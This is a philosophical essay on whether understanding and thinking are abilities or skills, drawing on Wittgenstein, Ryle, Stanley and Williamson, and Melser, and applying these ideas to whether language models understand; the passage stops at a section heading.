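# Understanding, thinking as a skill, and whether machines understand

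## What it means to call thinking a skill

Understanding is one of the main subjects of epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A person can know that it is raining by glancing out of the window, even if they know almost nothing else about rain. Understanding usually takes more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys views on which it involves grasping how things connect. A mechanic with this grasp can make sense of an engine she has never seen before and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Philosophers disagree about whether the grasp consists in abilities like these or in something in her head that gives rise to them. A related idea is that thinking itself is a skill, something that people learn, practise and can show to one another. Both ideas bear on the now practical question of whether an artificial system that answers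 questions and solves problems understands anything.

Suppose a man says he understands long division, but he has never been able to solve a problem like 952 divided by 7, explain the steps to a child, or find the mistake in a worked division. Most people would presumably say he doesn't understand it, but they could have two different reasons. They might think that understanding long division is just being able to do, explain and check divisions. Or they might think that understanding is an inner condition, and that his failures are excellent evidence he lacks it, because someone who had it would surely manage at least one of the three.

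A person's confidence does not settle whether they understand something. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people readily overrate their grasp of everyday mechanisms. Many believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, and turn out to be badly wrong.

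### Ability, skill, competence, performance

An ability is something a person or system can do in suitable conditions, even when not doing it now. A trained tennis player with no racquet or court nearby still has the ability to serve. Philosophers call this a general ability, and contrast it with the specific ability of a player standing at the line with ball and racquet in hand.

Many philosophers use "ability" more narrowly than this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), an ability relates an agent to an action. The power to speak French is therefore an ability, but the power to understand it is not, because understanding a sentence is typically not something one does. This definition would make the thesis that understanding is an ability false by definition, which is a poor reason to reject it. The wider sense, which counts such powers as abilities, also lets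 us discuss what machines can do without first deciding whether they are agents. Harding and Sharadin (2024) take this approach in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, proposing roughly that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

A skill is an ability that someone acquires and improves by practice or teaching, and exercises with some control. Control distinguishes skills from habits, which also come from practice. *Skill* (Pavese, 2026) describes people with ideomotor apraxia, a disorder that often follows a stroke. Such a person may be unable to make the sign of the cross on request, yet do so without trouble when entering a church. Pavese interprets this as a habit that has survived the loss of the skill, since the person can no longer make the movement at will.

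Pavese does not count reasoning in general as a skill. Like memory and attention, it develops to some degree in every healthy human across very different surroundings, and nearly every task draws on it. Mathematical reasoning does count, because people build it up by applying their general faculties to a particular field. Her account therefore supports the slogan that thinking is a skill only for particular kinds of thinking, such as long division. She is tidying up the word "skill", not reporting ordinary usage (Gilbert Ryle, the twentieth-century philosopher whose work began the modern debate, sometimes called reasoning a skill without qualification). Someone who wants to defend the broader claim would have to show that general reasoning is learned and controlled in the way that arithmetic is.

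Performance is what a person or system does on a particular occasion or test. Competence is the underlying ability, which a performance may reveal, hide or falsely suggest. The terms come from linguistics. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. Infants are a better example. They drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float in mid-air, they stared measurably longer than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that infants do expect unsupported objects to fall, and that their poor motor control had hidden this.

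Someone can also perform well without having the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error. Perhaps he has memorised the labels of these particular vases, or perhaps he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries in this batch happen to be the battered ones. Either way, his score isn't evidence that he can detect a forgery. But Harding and Sharadin concede that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase there is, or if his shortcut gave the right answer on all of them, it would seem fair to say that he can detect forgeries.

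### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who says that thinking is a skill may be asserting any or all of the following.

1. Thinking is learnable: training could produce it.
2. Thinking must have been learned: whoever can think acquired the ability by training.
3. Thinking is demonstrable: a thinker could, in principle, show it to others in behaviour.
4. Thinking must have been demonstrated: nobody counts as a thinker who has not already shown it.

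These are easy to run together, and none of them follows from the one before it.

Long division is learnable, since schools teach it, but a pocket calculator can divide without having learned to, because engineers built the procedure into its circuits. One may reasonably doubt that the calculator understands division. But doubting it because the calculator never learned adds the premise that understanding depends on how it was acquired, and that premise is disputed even for people. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone reading a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, every one of which the reader's dyslexia happens to turn into a truth. Kvanvig holds that this reader can come to understand the subject, provided the pieces fit together properly in the reader's mind. Duncan Pritchard and others reply that understanding must be acquired in the right way, and that a one-in-a-billion accident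 does not qualify.

Having learned something also does not guarantee that one can show it. Pavese borrows a case in which a woman has learned French, but a sorcerer resolves to stop her from ever speaking it. She still has the ability, though no one will ever hear her use it. A defender of demonstrability will answer that she would speak if the sorcerer left her alone, and that "in principle" was meant to cover this. That may be right, but the defender must then set aside every obstacle, however permanent, and explain why obstacles may be set aside when missing abilities may not. Mental arithmetic is a clearer example. Nobody needs a hand or a voice to do a sum in their head, so learning to do sums does not bring with it any outward means of showing that one can.

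A skill can be demonstrable even if it has never been demonstrated. For example, a tennis player might teach herself against a wall, unobserved, and move away before playing anyone. No one has seen her serve, but she could show it to anyone who lent her a racquet.

Displaying a behaviour does not imply having learned it, either. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz observed that female mallards raised entirely among pintail ducks ignored the pintail drakes, but began the courtship behaviour of their own species when they first saw a male mallard. They displayed this behaviour without having had any opportunity to learn it.

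A skill can be learned without being taught. Pavese allows for a creature of a solitary species that acquires an ability by its own efforts and could neither receive nor give instruction. A skill can also be demonstrated in more than one way. A retired ski instructor with bad knees can no longer ski down the slope, but may still be able to tell a pupil how to do it. Unlike the instructor, who fails only at doing, the man with the long division failed at doing, explaining and checking, which is why his case seems so clear.

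### What understanding is and what gives it away

Aristotle wrote that being able to teach is a sign of whether someone knows. He also held, at least of crafts such as medicine and painting, that anyone who has the craft must be able to teach it. Pavese accepts that somebody can teach a skill, but denies that everyone who has the skill must be able to, because teaching is a separate skill that an excellent practitioner may lack. Aristotle's first remark treats the ability to teach as evidence of knowledge, much as crowd noise is evidence of who won a football match. Such evidence can be missing or misleading even when the person has the knowledge. His second remark makes the ability to teach a constitutive condition, meaning that it is part of what having the craft is, just as scoring more goals than the other side is what winning consists in.

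Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, built an example to show how much turns on this. Two systems predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. The first, LOOK-UP, stores a finite table of measured falls and returns the matching entry. The second, EQUATION, computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores the resistance of the air, which the measurements include. Two scientists accept all these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks that test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode takes the score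 as indirect evidence only, looks at how each system works, and gives the verdict to EQUATION.

Suppose the table holds only whole seconds, and we ask both systems how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds. EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, which is about 30.6 metres. LOOK-UP can't answer, because it has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none for 2.5.

Dr Decode will see the 2.5-second fall as support for what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal representations or procedures. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not, even when their answers agree. But the fall also changes the verdict under the rival, ability-based account, on which understanding consists in being able to do certain things. If the relevant ability is predicting falls in general, including those not in any table, EQUATION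 has it and LOOK-UP lacks it. Dr Benchmark equated the ability with the score on one test, and so preferred LOOK-UP. Few researchers do this. Chen and colleagues point out that those who run such tests normally treat the result as evidence of some more general ability. So performance can be merely evidence of understanding on either account, whether understanding is an ability or, as Dr Decode holds, an inner structure.

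The example therefore separates a crude ability-based account from a better one, and leaves the better one in agreement with its rival. Pulling them apart takes a different case. Give LOOK-UP a rule for averaging neighbouring entries and, if its measurements are close to the ideal values of 19.6 and 44.1 metres, it will answer 31.9 for the 2.5-second fall, which is wrong by little more than a metre. Give it an entry for every hundredth of a second and the difference all but disappears. At some point the table does whatever the formula does, much as Kevin would if he had memorised every vase, and the two accounts have to part. (Ned Block's imagined machine, which converses by looking up its replies, presses the same point for talk.)

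Each account has an unresolved difficulty. An ability-based account must specify which ability a set of successes reveals. EQUATION does well for compact objects falling through little air but would do badly with a feather, so it is unclear whether it understands falling objects or something narrower. A model-based account must specify which internal properties matter, and must also cover cases where those properties are present but unused. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person regularly misapplied it, many would hesitate to say the person understood the law. This is one reason to take abilities seriously, and some philosophers combine the two accounts, requiring both the ability and the right internal properties.

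Chen and colleagues describe two conditions that one could add to either account. The first, a history requirement they call "etiology-based," is that the system must have acquired its ability or representation in the right way. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never met a second patient, Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, because nothing else differs. The second condition is conscious experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is may mean that the girl has not felt it, however well she uses the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here, the experience may only be how a person acquires the right representation,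 and not part of the understanding itself.

Neither addition clearly settles whether the two systems understand. LOOK-UP's entries may come from measurements of real falls, which would tie it firmly to the world, but only to those falls. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from. Experience does not distinguish the two systems. Chen and colleagues do not choose among the accounts. They ask anyone who claims that a system understands something to name the system, the thing understood, and the account the claim relies on.

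### Language models

The current dispute centres on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights, and it is first trained to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given "To be or not to", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers repeat this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then adapts the model with examples of good responses and human judgements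 of which outputs are better, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the preferred outputs. Developers further train so-called reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not literally a gigantic LOOK-UP. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only so much, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. It does not follow that they resemble EQUATION. Millière and Buckner treat success on a test as defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can cancel it, such as the discovery that the test questions were in the training data.

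Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but no one would conclude that it can add. Similarly, failing a task may not show that a model lacks the skill, since rewording the prompt can raise its score without changing its weights.

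## The case that understanding is an ability

The view that understanding is an ability still draws on arguments that Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle made in England in the 1940s. When a student staring at a proof suddenly says "Now I get it", it is natural to suppose that her understanding is whatever happened in her mind at that moment, and that the correct answers she gives afterwards are only its effects. Both philosophers attacked this view. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) looked for a mental event that could amount to understanding and did not find one. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) denied that a prior thought is what makes an action intelligent.

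### A picture, a feeling or a mechanism

Wittgenstein begins by asking how a person can grasp the use of a word such as "cube" in an instant, when using the word takes time. Having a picture in mind, such as a drawing of a cube, doesn't explain this, because the picture can be applied in different ways. Someone with that drawing in mind might call a triangular prism a cube, and under some methods of projection the prism would fit the drawing. Picturing the method of projection too, perhaps as two cubes joined by lines, doesn't help, because people could also apply that diagram in different ways. Two people could therefore have the same image in mind and mean different things by the word. Wittgenstein adds that the picture might as well be a drawing on the table, and nobody would think that having such a drawing is enough to understand "cube".

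His next candidate is a state of consciousness, like pain or excitement. Such states last for a while, grow stronger or weaker, and stop. A man can have been in continuous pain since yesterday, but if he has understood a word since yesterday, it would be odd to say that he has understood it "continuously", or to ask whether he went on understanding it while he slept. Arguments from how people talk have limits. This one makes a good case that understanding is not something felt, but it does not rule out a state that nobody feels.

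The third candidate is such a state, a condition of the brain or of some mental apparatus that produces correct use. Wittgenstein calls this a disposition, and objects that it would need two separate criteria: how the apparatus is built, and what the person does. This is the least developed of his objections. Plenty of ordinary conditions have two criteria. A doctor can recognise an infection by the fever or by a blood culture, and the infection is no less real for that. A defender of the model-based account can say that the inner state is the understanding, and that people first came to notice it through performance.

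Wittgenstein gives a better answer in a later passage about reading. A teacher trains a pupil to read aloud and eventually says that the pupil can read. Which was the first word the pupil really read? For a machine that turns marks into sounds, it was the first word after someone connected the right wires. Wittgenstein thinks the question makes no sense for the pupil, because what changed was what the pupil did, and the teacher had no other standard. One may object that we would find the first word if we knew enough about the brain. Wittgenstein replies only that this is an assumption, which leaves the matter to physiologists. But a physiologist could identify the relevant connection in the brain only by studying pupils who could already read by the teacher's standard, so performance would still have priority in deciding which brain states count.

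### "Now I can go on"

To examine the moment when someone suddenly understands, Wittgenstein describes one person, A, writing down numbers while another, B, tries to find the law behind them. A writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and B says "Now I can go on!"

B may have been trying out formulas, hit on n² + n − 1 when A wrote 19, and seen 29 confirm it. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have recognised the series, or simply carried on writing with a feeling of "that's easy". No single experience is common to all these cases, and none of them is enough for understanding. The formula could occur to a child who had overheard it and did not know that n² means n times n.

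Wittgenstein thinks it is muddled to infer that the real understanding must be a further process hidden behind the formula and the feeling. B said he understood because he did understand, and he was not reporting on anything hidden from himself. In Wittgenstein's view, the circumstances justify what B said, since he has learned algebra and has used such formulas before. "Now I can go on" is then more like a signal than a description of B's mind, and others judge it by what he does next. Wittgenstein also remarks that the word "know" is closely related to "can" and "understand".

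But Wittgenstein doesn't say that B understood only if B goes on to write 41. If B picks up the pencil, hesitates and gets stuck, Wittgenstein says that in some cases we would call B mistaken, and in others we would say that B could go on a moment ago and now cannot. The second verdict seems right if a door slammed and made B forget the formula, so B can have the ability for a moment and never use it.

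### The pupil who writes 1004

Having an ability usually means getting things right, which raises the question of what makes one continuation of a series right. Wittgenstein imagines a teacher instructing a pupil in the series of whole numbers. Early on, the pupil may copy the figures in random order or make a systematic mistake, such as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and there is no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. If all goes well, he eventually continues the series by himself, but no particular number marks the point at which the teacher may say that he has mastered the system.

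The teacher then moves on to other series. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the teacher tests him on such exercises up to 1000. When she asks him to go beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She protests, and he answers that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally takes her order to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

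The pupil's reading is strange, but it fits his earlier work. If he has just written n, the teacher's rule says that the next number is always n + 2. The pupil's rule says that it is n + 2 while n is below 1000, and n + 4 from 1000 until 2000. The two rules agree on all 500 steps from 0 to 1000. Testing him up to 2000 would not have removed the problem, because another rule differs from the teacher's only after 2000.

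The same holds for A's series, even if we insist on a single algebraic formula. Take

n² + n − 1 + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

where k is any fixed number. For n = 1 to 5 one of the brackets is zero, so the long product vanishes and the formula gives 1, 5, 11, 19 and 29 as before. For n = 6 the brackets multiply to 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and the sixth number is 41 + 120k. With k = 0 it is 41, with k = 1 it is 161, and with k = 1/120 it is 42. A suitable k gives any sixth number one likes. Every finite run of answers fits infinitely many rules, and a tester who gives a language model a number series to continue is in the teacher's position.

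The teacher will say that she meant 1002 to come after 1000. Wittgenstein agrees that she did, but denies that she must have thought of that step when she gave the order. She certainly didn't think of writing 100,036 after 100,034. Her claim means roughly that, if asked what follows 1000, she would have said 1002. She can't settle the matter by adding a rule for interpreting "+2" either, because the pupil could take that rule in an unexpected way too. If he had only interpretation to go on, he could make any number accord or conflict with the order, so there would be no such thing as following the order or breaking it.

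Wittgenstein concludes that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show it when they follow or break rules in actual cases. Teaching depends on this. The teacher writes a few steps, the pupil copies her, and she approves, stops him or urges him on. Most people react to this training in the same way and write 1002 without choosing among interpretations. Someone asked to justify the step soon runs out of reasons and can only say that this is what we do. The pupil's 1004 is a mistake relative to this shared practice. Without any such practice, there would be no difference between following the rule and merely thinking that one was following it.

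Wittgenstein's account leaves room for someone to understand a rule without having been taught it, because he treats training and custom differently. When he asks what a signpost has to do with a walker's actions, he answers that the walker's training explains how she came to react as she does. He adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts. This custom is part of what following the sign is, and training is how human beings come to take part in it. Similarly, he says that pointing at things and naming them matters in teaching words because human beings learn that way, not because one couldn't imagine otherwise. He also imagines people who speak only in monologue, and thinks an explorer might manage to translate them.

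The ability-based account has to explain what makes the normal pupil's ability the ability to add 2, and not the ability to add 2 only up to some enormous number that he will never reach. His actual dispositions don't settle this, because he will die after finitely many sums and is also disposed to make mistakes when he is tired. Saul Kripke pressed this objection in 1982 against attempts to explain meaning by dispositions alone. The account's best reply is that an ability is an ability to get something right, and that the standard of rightness comes from the practice in which the pupil learned to add. This reply seems reasonable, but it means that a list of a person's own movements, however long, is not enough to determine what that person understands.

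### Ryle's regress

Ryle was interested in what makes a performance intelligent, more than in what makes an answer correct. A clock keeps good time and a circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either of them intelligent. He says an intelligent performer applies a standard rather than just meeting it. She tries to get things right, and she watches for errors and corrects them.

One explanation is that she first thinks about what to do and then does it. The chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks, and the chess player runs over the rules before she moves. Ryle calls this the "intellectualist legend". He points out that many skilled people, such as wits, cannot state any rules for what they do well, and that people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. His main objection, though, is a regress:

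1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers a proposition about how to act, and that the action gets its intelligence from this considering.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. Stupid considering would not make the action intelligent, so the considering must be intelligent.
4. By the opening supposition, the agent must then have considered beforehand how to consider, and before that how to consider that, without end.
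5. No one can complete an endless series of thoughts before acting, yet people do act intelligently. The supposition is therefore false.

Much of the argument depends on the third step, which Ryle supports with examples. A man about to swim out to a drowning person must recall a relevant maxim, not a cooking recipe or a law of logic, and recalling the right one already takes good sense. He must also apply the maxim to this particular sea and swimmer. Someone may accept all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy and still be a poor general, because no principle contains instructions for every situation it covers. Wittgenstein made a similar point about pictures and formulas, which also leave open how they should be applied.

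The argument shows that planning cannot be the source of all intelligence in action, because planning itself takes intelligence. People still often plan, and often act better for it. Ryle proposes that acting intelligently means doing one thing in a certain manner. A clown who trips on purpose may move exactly like a clumsy man, but the audience admires the skilful tripping itself, not a second performance inside his head.

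Lewis Carroll had published a related regress about logic in 1895. Suppose a reasoner accepts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, but won't conclude that Socrates is mortal until he has accepted, as a further premise, the rule that permits the step. He then has three premises and needs another rule to get from them to the conclusion, and so on. Ryle's answer is that knowing a rule of logic is being able to make such steps. Corine Besson, in *Knowing how to reason logically*, takes Carroll's regress to be the central motive for this account. She finds the account inadequate, partly because it does not explain how ordinary reasoners might exercise the knowledge it attributes to them. Her complaint seems fair as far as it goes, since calling reasoning a skill does not explain how the skill works.

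### Drill and training

If a performance is intelligent because of how it is done, Ryle has to explain how doing something intelligently differs from doing it out of habit, since the two may look the same from outside. For example, one boy may give the answer to a multiplication by rote while thinking about cricket, while another gives the same answer by working it out.

Ryle distinguishes habits from skills partly by how people acquire them. Habits come from drill. Recruits learn to slope arms, and children learn the multiplication tables, by repetition until they can do them in their sleep. Skills such as map-reading, which no one expects a soldier to do in his sleep, take training. Training includes a good deal of drill, but it also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. Each performance of a habit is a copy of the last, whereas a mountaineer crossing icy rocks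 in the dark tests her footing, avoids repeating a slip, and keeps using a trick that worked. She is teaching herself to walk there as she goes, so in Ryle's words "the agent is still learning".

Taken strictly, the requirement that a skilled performer keep improving seems too demanding. A seventy-year-old violinist may have stopped improving years ago, but she isn't playing from blind habit if she still adjusts to the hall and recovers from a wrong note. A more plausible requirement is that she respond to how the performance is going. Will Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, draws a fuller contrast between skill and habit from Ryle's book. A skilled person characteristically pays heed to what she is doing, can adapt to varied conditions, acquired the skill by learning and not by mere drill, and uses it in activities besides the main one. Small also points out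 that Ryle treats both sloping arms and smoking as habits, though the first is something a soldier can do and the second is something a smoker tends to do.

The range of activities matters most for understanding. Ryle says that onlookers who wonder whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck should look at his other shots, at whether he copes when the wind rises or the target moves, and at the advice he gives his neighbour. A modest collection of such signs usually settles the question, though no single one does. Likewise, someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch can use that knowledge to tie one, spot another person's mistake, predict where a bad knot will slip, or imagine the knot with no string at hand. Ryle counts following what someone else does as one of these uses, and so concludes that "understanding is a part of knowing how".

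He allows that a sailor may recognise a badly tied knot without being able to explain how to tie it, and that a good drama critic may be a mediocre actor. But he still holds that a critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew. That looks wrong, because a woman paralysed from birth might follow football better than most players, predicting passes and explaining why a defence collapsed. Predicting and explaining are abilities too, but if they are enough for understanding football, then understanding it doesn't require any competence at playing it. The example is therefore a stronger objection to the thesis that understanding is the same ability as the performer's than to the thesis that it is an ability at all.

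Ryle also accepts that someone can learn a skill without lessons. A boy might learn chess without ever hearing the rules, by watching others and noticing which of his own moves they allow. Small ties skill more closely to teaching than Ryle does, and holds that an acquired disposition isn't a skill unless people characteristically acquire it through teaching. Derek Melser later built on Ryle's work with a theory that thinking is something people learn by doing it together.

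### The silent thinker

The view that understanding is an ability seems hardest to apply to silent thinking, because there is no performance to observe. Ryle argued in 1949 that silence is only a convenience. Children talk aloud before they talk to themselves, and read aloud before they read silently. A boy who does his sums on paper is thinking as much as one who does them in his head.

This shows that thinking need not be silent, but it doesn't explain what silent thinking is. Ryle knew that saying words to oneself isn't enough to count as thinking, because a person can run through a jingle in his head without thinking about anything. For the rest of his life, he returned to the question of what a man is doing when he sits and thinks, using the example of Rodin's statue *Le Penseur* ("The Thinker"), which shows a man sitting with his chin on his hand.

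In a 1968 lecture, Ryle compared two boys who each quickly close and open the right eye. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking to an accomplice. A camera would record the same movement for both. The winker is doing a single thing, which is closing his eye in order to signal in a code the accomplice knows. A third boy might close his eye to make fun of the winker, and a fourth might practise the parody in front of a mirror. Ryle called a report of the bare movement a "thin" description, and one that includes the purpose and setting a "thick" description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* gives his parallel case of a statesman who ends a war by writing the seven letters of his surname. On a thin description, *Le Penseur* may be murmuring syllables to himself, while on a thick one he is trying them out to see whether they lead anywhere useful.

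Bernard Williams, who had known Ryle, reviewed the late essays in the London Review of Books and called them "mannered, empty and unconvincing". He thought Ryle had identified a real gap in his earlier book but filled it with adverbs, as when the thinker hums his notes "experimentally, suspiciously, cancellingly". This is harsh, but the comparison with the wink does fail in an important way. The accomplice can tell a wink from a twitch because he knows the code, but nobody can tell in this way whether a man sitting still is thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes on Ryle's behalf that in some cases only the thinker can say whether he is solving a problem or letting his mind wander. He could tell us, or show us the proof when he has it, so his thinking may well be demonstrable. But Ryle gives no reason to think that being demonstrable is what makes it thinking.

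The difficulty concerns thinking more than understanding. *Le Penseur* starts pondering, continues for a while and stops, but he understands geometry the whole time he sits there. Ryle called thinking "a consortium of competences and skills", like fencing, in one of his later papers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*. But a fencer's skill is distinct from a fencing bout, which is an event. Someone can accept that episodes of thinking occur in private and still hold that understanding is an ability that those episodes exercise.

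### Why this is not behaviourism

Readers have often taken Ryle for a behaviourist, someone who thinks that talk about the mind is really about behaviour. Anthony Kenny, who modelled *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989) on Ryle's book, drew a distinction that helps show why an ability-based account need not be behaviourist. He separates an ability from its exercise and from its vehicle, the physical feature that gives something the ability. Whisky has the power to make people drunk. It exercises this power only when someone drinks it, and the vehicle is the alcohol it contains. A chemist can measure the alcohol in an unopened bottle, but the power itself has no weight or volume.

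A person who understands long division exercises that ability when working out that 952 divided by 7 is 136. The ability's vehicle is presumably some condition of the brain. The ability is distinct from both its exercise and its vehicle, and the person still has it while asleep. Kenny thinks behaviourists confuse abilities with their exercise, while those who identify the mind with the brain confuse abilities with their vehicles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Ryle, using the example of a man who knows French. We still say he knows French if he fails to respond when drunk or in a panic, and no finite list of things he would do in various conditions could replace that claim.

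Kenny's distinction clarifies the dispute with the model-based account but doesn't settle it. If two drinks intoxicated through different chemicals, we would still say they had the same power. EQUATION and a sufficiently detailed LOOK-UP likewise have nearly the same ability but quite different vehicles, so an ability-based account treats them as nearly equal in understanding. Anyone who finds this absurd thinks the vehicle matters in its own right, and must explain why it matters here but not for drinks.

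### Is knowing how only knowing a fact?

The best-known attack on Ryle comes from Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. Knowing where the station is means knowing a fact that answers the question "Where is it?" By analogy, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. But a woman who has never ridden can watch a cyclist, know that *that* is a way for her to ride, and still fall off when she tries. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the rider must think of the method in a practical way, which they call a practical mode of presentation. This addition may undermine their view, because thinking of the method in a practical way may turn out to mean being able to use it, or something close to that.

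Stefan Brandt (2025) argues in *Ryle vs. intellectualism* that the contrast between the two sides is less clear than most people assume, because Stanley and Williamson never give a clear and meaningful account of what knowing how is. He blames this on a style of philosophical analysis that Ryle himself had used and later abandoned.

Stanley also answers the regress argument, which assumes that people use factual knowledge only by first considering it. Carl Ginet had already given a counterexample in 1975. A man leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using his knowledge that this will open it, without reciting anything to himself. If factual knowledge can guide action directly, the endless series of thoughts never starts. The regress argument therefore does not refute *every* view on which factual knowledge guides intelligent action.

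Small replies that the example of the man opening a door leaves something unexplained. The man may know a dozen ways to open it, including kicking it and asking someone else to do it, and his choice among them can be clever or stupid. If he chooses the knob, he may turn it so hard that it comes off. If the "way" he knows is as general as turning the knob, knowing it doesn't explain the good sense he shows in the details. If each way is specified down to the last detail, carrying it out needs no further explanation, but he has vastly more ways to choose from, and the facts he knows don't determine which he chooses. Stanley says that automatic mechanisms handle the choice and the details by applying a person's knowledge to the situation. Small objects that such mechanisms also widen our pupils in fading light, and nobody gets credit for that.

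This is a good objection to Stanley, although it is less clear that Ryle does better. Saying that the man opens the door with heed, exercising a flexible skill, describes the good sense we wanted explained. Small admits that Ryle mainly tells us what an agent's awareness of her own action is not. He defends Ryle chiefly by reinterpreting the question Ryle was asking. On his reading, Ryle wanted to know what makes actions intelligent, and had no general theory that knowing how to do something equals being able to do it. Michael Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, supports this reading with evidence that people actually held the legend in the early twentieth century, and that Ryle was looking for a third way between it and the "anti-intellectualism" of the time. The reading also helps with the retired ski instructor, who seems to know how to ski although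 he can no longer do it because of his knees.

John Hyman criticizes Ryle from nearly the opposite direction. He argues that knowing a fact is itself an ability, the ability to be guided by that fact, so we don't need a separate category of knowing how. Matt Dougherty (2025), in *Hyman, Ryle, and the Unity of Knowledge*, replies that Ryle discusses two notions of factual knowledge and endorses only one, and that Hyman has no plausible answer to Ryle's arguments that knowing how comes first. Even if Hyman is right, his view would not weaken the ability-based account of understanding, because factual knowledge would then be an ability too.

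Stanley and Williamson pose a greater threat to the ability view, but their argument wouldn't revive the idea that understanding is a mental click. If they are right, to understand long division is to know certain facts about ways of dividing. People know facts while they are asleep, and can know them without ever using them, so this knowledge isn't an event either. The arguments about the formula that occurs to B, and about the good sense that planning itself requires, therefore still support the view that understanding is more like an ability than a mental episode. They don't support identifying it with behaviour: B could go on before the door slammed, and a marksman who misses today may still know how to shoot. They also don't establish which abilities a person needs in order to understand something, since the woman who follows football understands it without being able to play.

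## Arguments that thinking must be taught and shown

Derek Melser argued that people have to learn thinking from one another, and that it starts as something they do together in plain view. Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher of logic and language, argued that a speaker's understanding of a sentence includes only what the speaker could show in using it. These claims are stronger than those of Wittgenstein and Ryle, who came earlier. Both wrote a good deal about pupils and teachers, but neither argued that understanding something requires having had a teacher. Ryle also left open whether being able to show one's silent thinking is part of what makes it thinking.

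### Thinking as an action

Melser (2004), in *The Act of Thinking*, holds that thinking is something a person does, not a process that happens inside the person. Max Hocutt's 2005 review of the book illustrates the contrast with eating and digesting. A woman eats her lunch, but digestion goes on inside her whatever she does next. Many cognitive scientists would class thinking with digestion, as the work of an organ, while Melser classes it with eating. His doctoral thesis, *Incipient action* (Melser, 2000), argues that thinking has no organ of its own, unlike breathing, which has the lungs. He compares thinking with being careful, which no part of the body specialises in. Someone can be careful with her hands while pouring acid, or with her words in a letter to her landlord.

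According to Robert Wilson's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Melser begins with five features that thinking has and natural processes lack. People are aware of their own thinking, other people cannot observe it, it is voluntary, it is open to moral judgement, and people have to learn it. For example, a woman on a bus who is planning a burglary knows that she is planning it, the other passengers can't tell, she could stop, she deserves blame for it, and she once learned how to plan. Her digestion, a natural process, has none of these features, except perhaps that other people can't observe it.

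The five features on the list fit planning better than they fit thinking in Melser's sense. Hocutt reports that Melser includes everything Descartes called consciousness, including perceiving, remembering, desiring and feeling. Wilson objects that only some of this has the five features. A song stuck in someone's head isn't voluntary, and nobody deserves praise or blame for noticing that the light is on. Melser could restrict his theory to deliberate thinking, where it is most plausible, but he would then have to admit that some of what he calls thinking may be a natural process.

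### From counting together to counting alone

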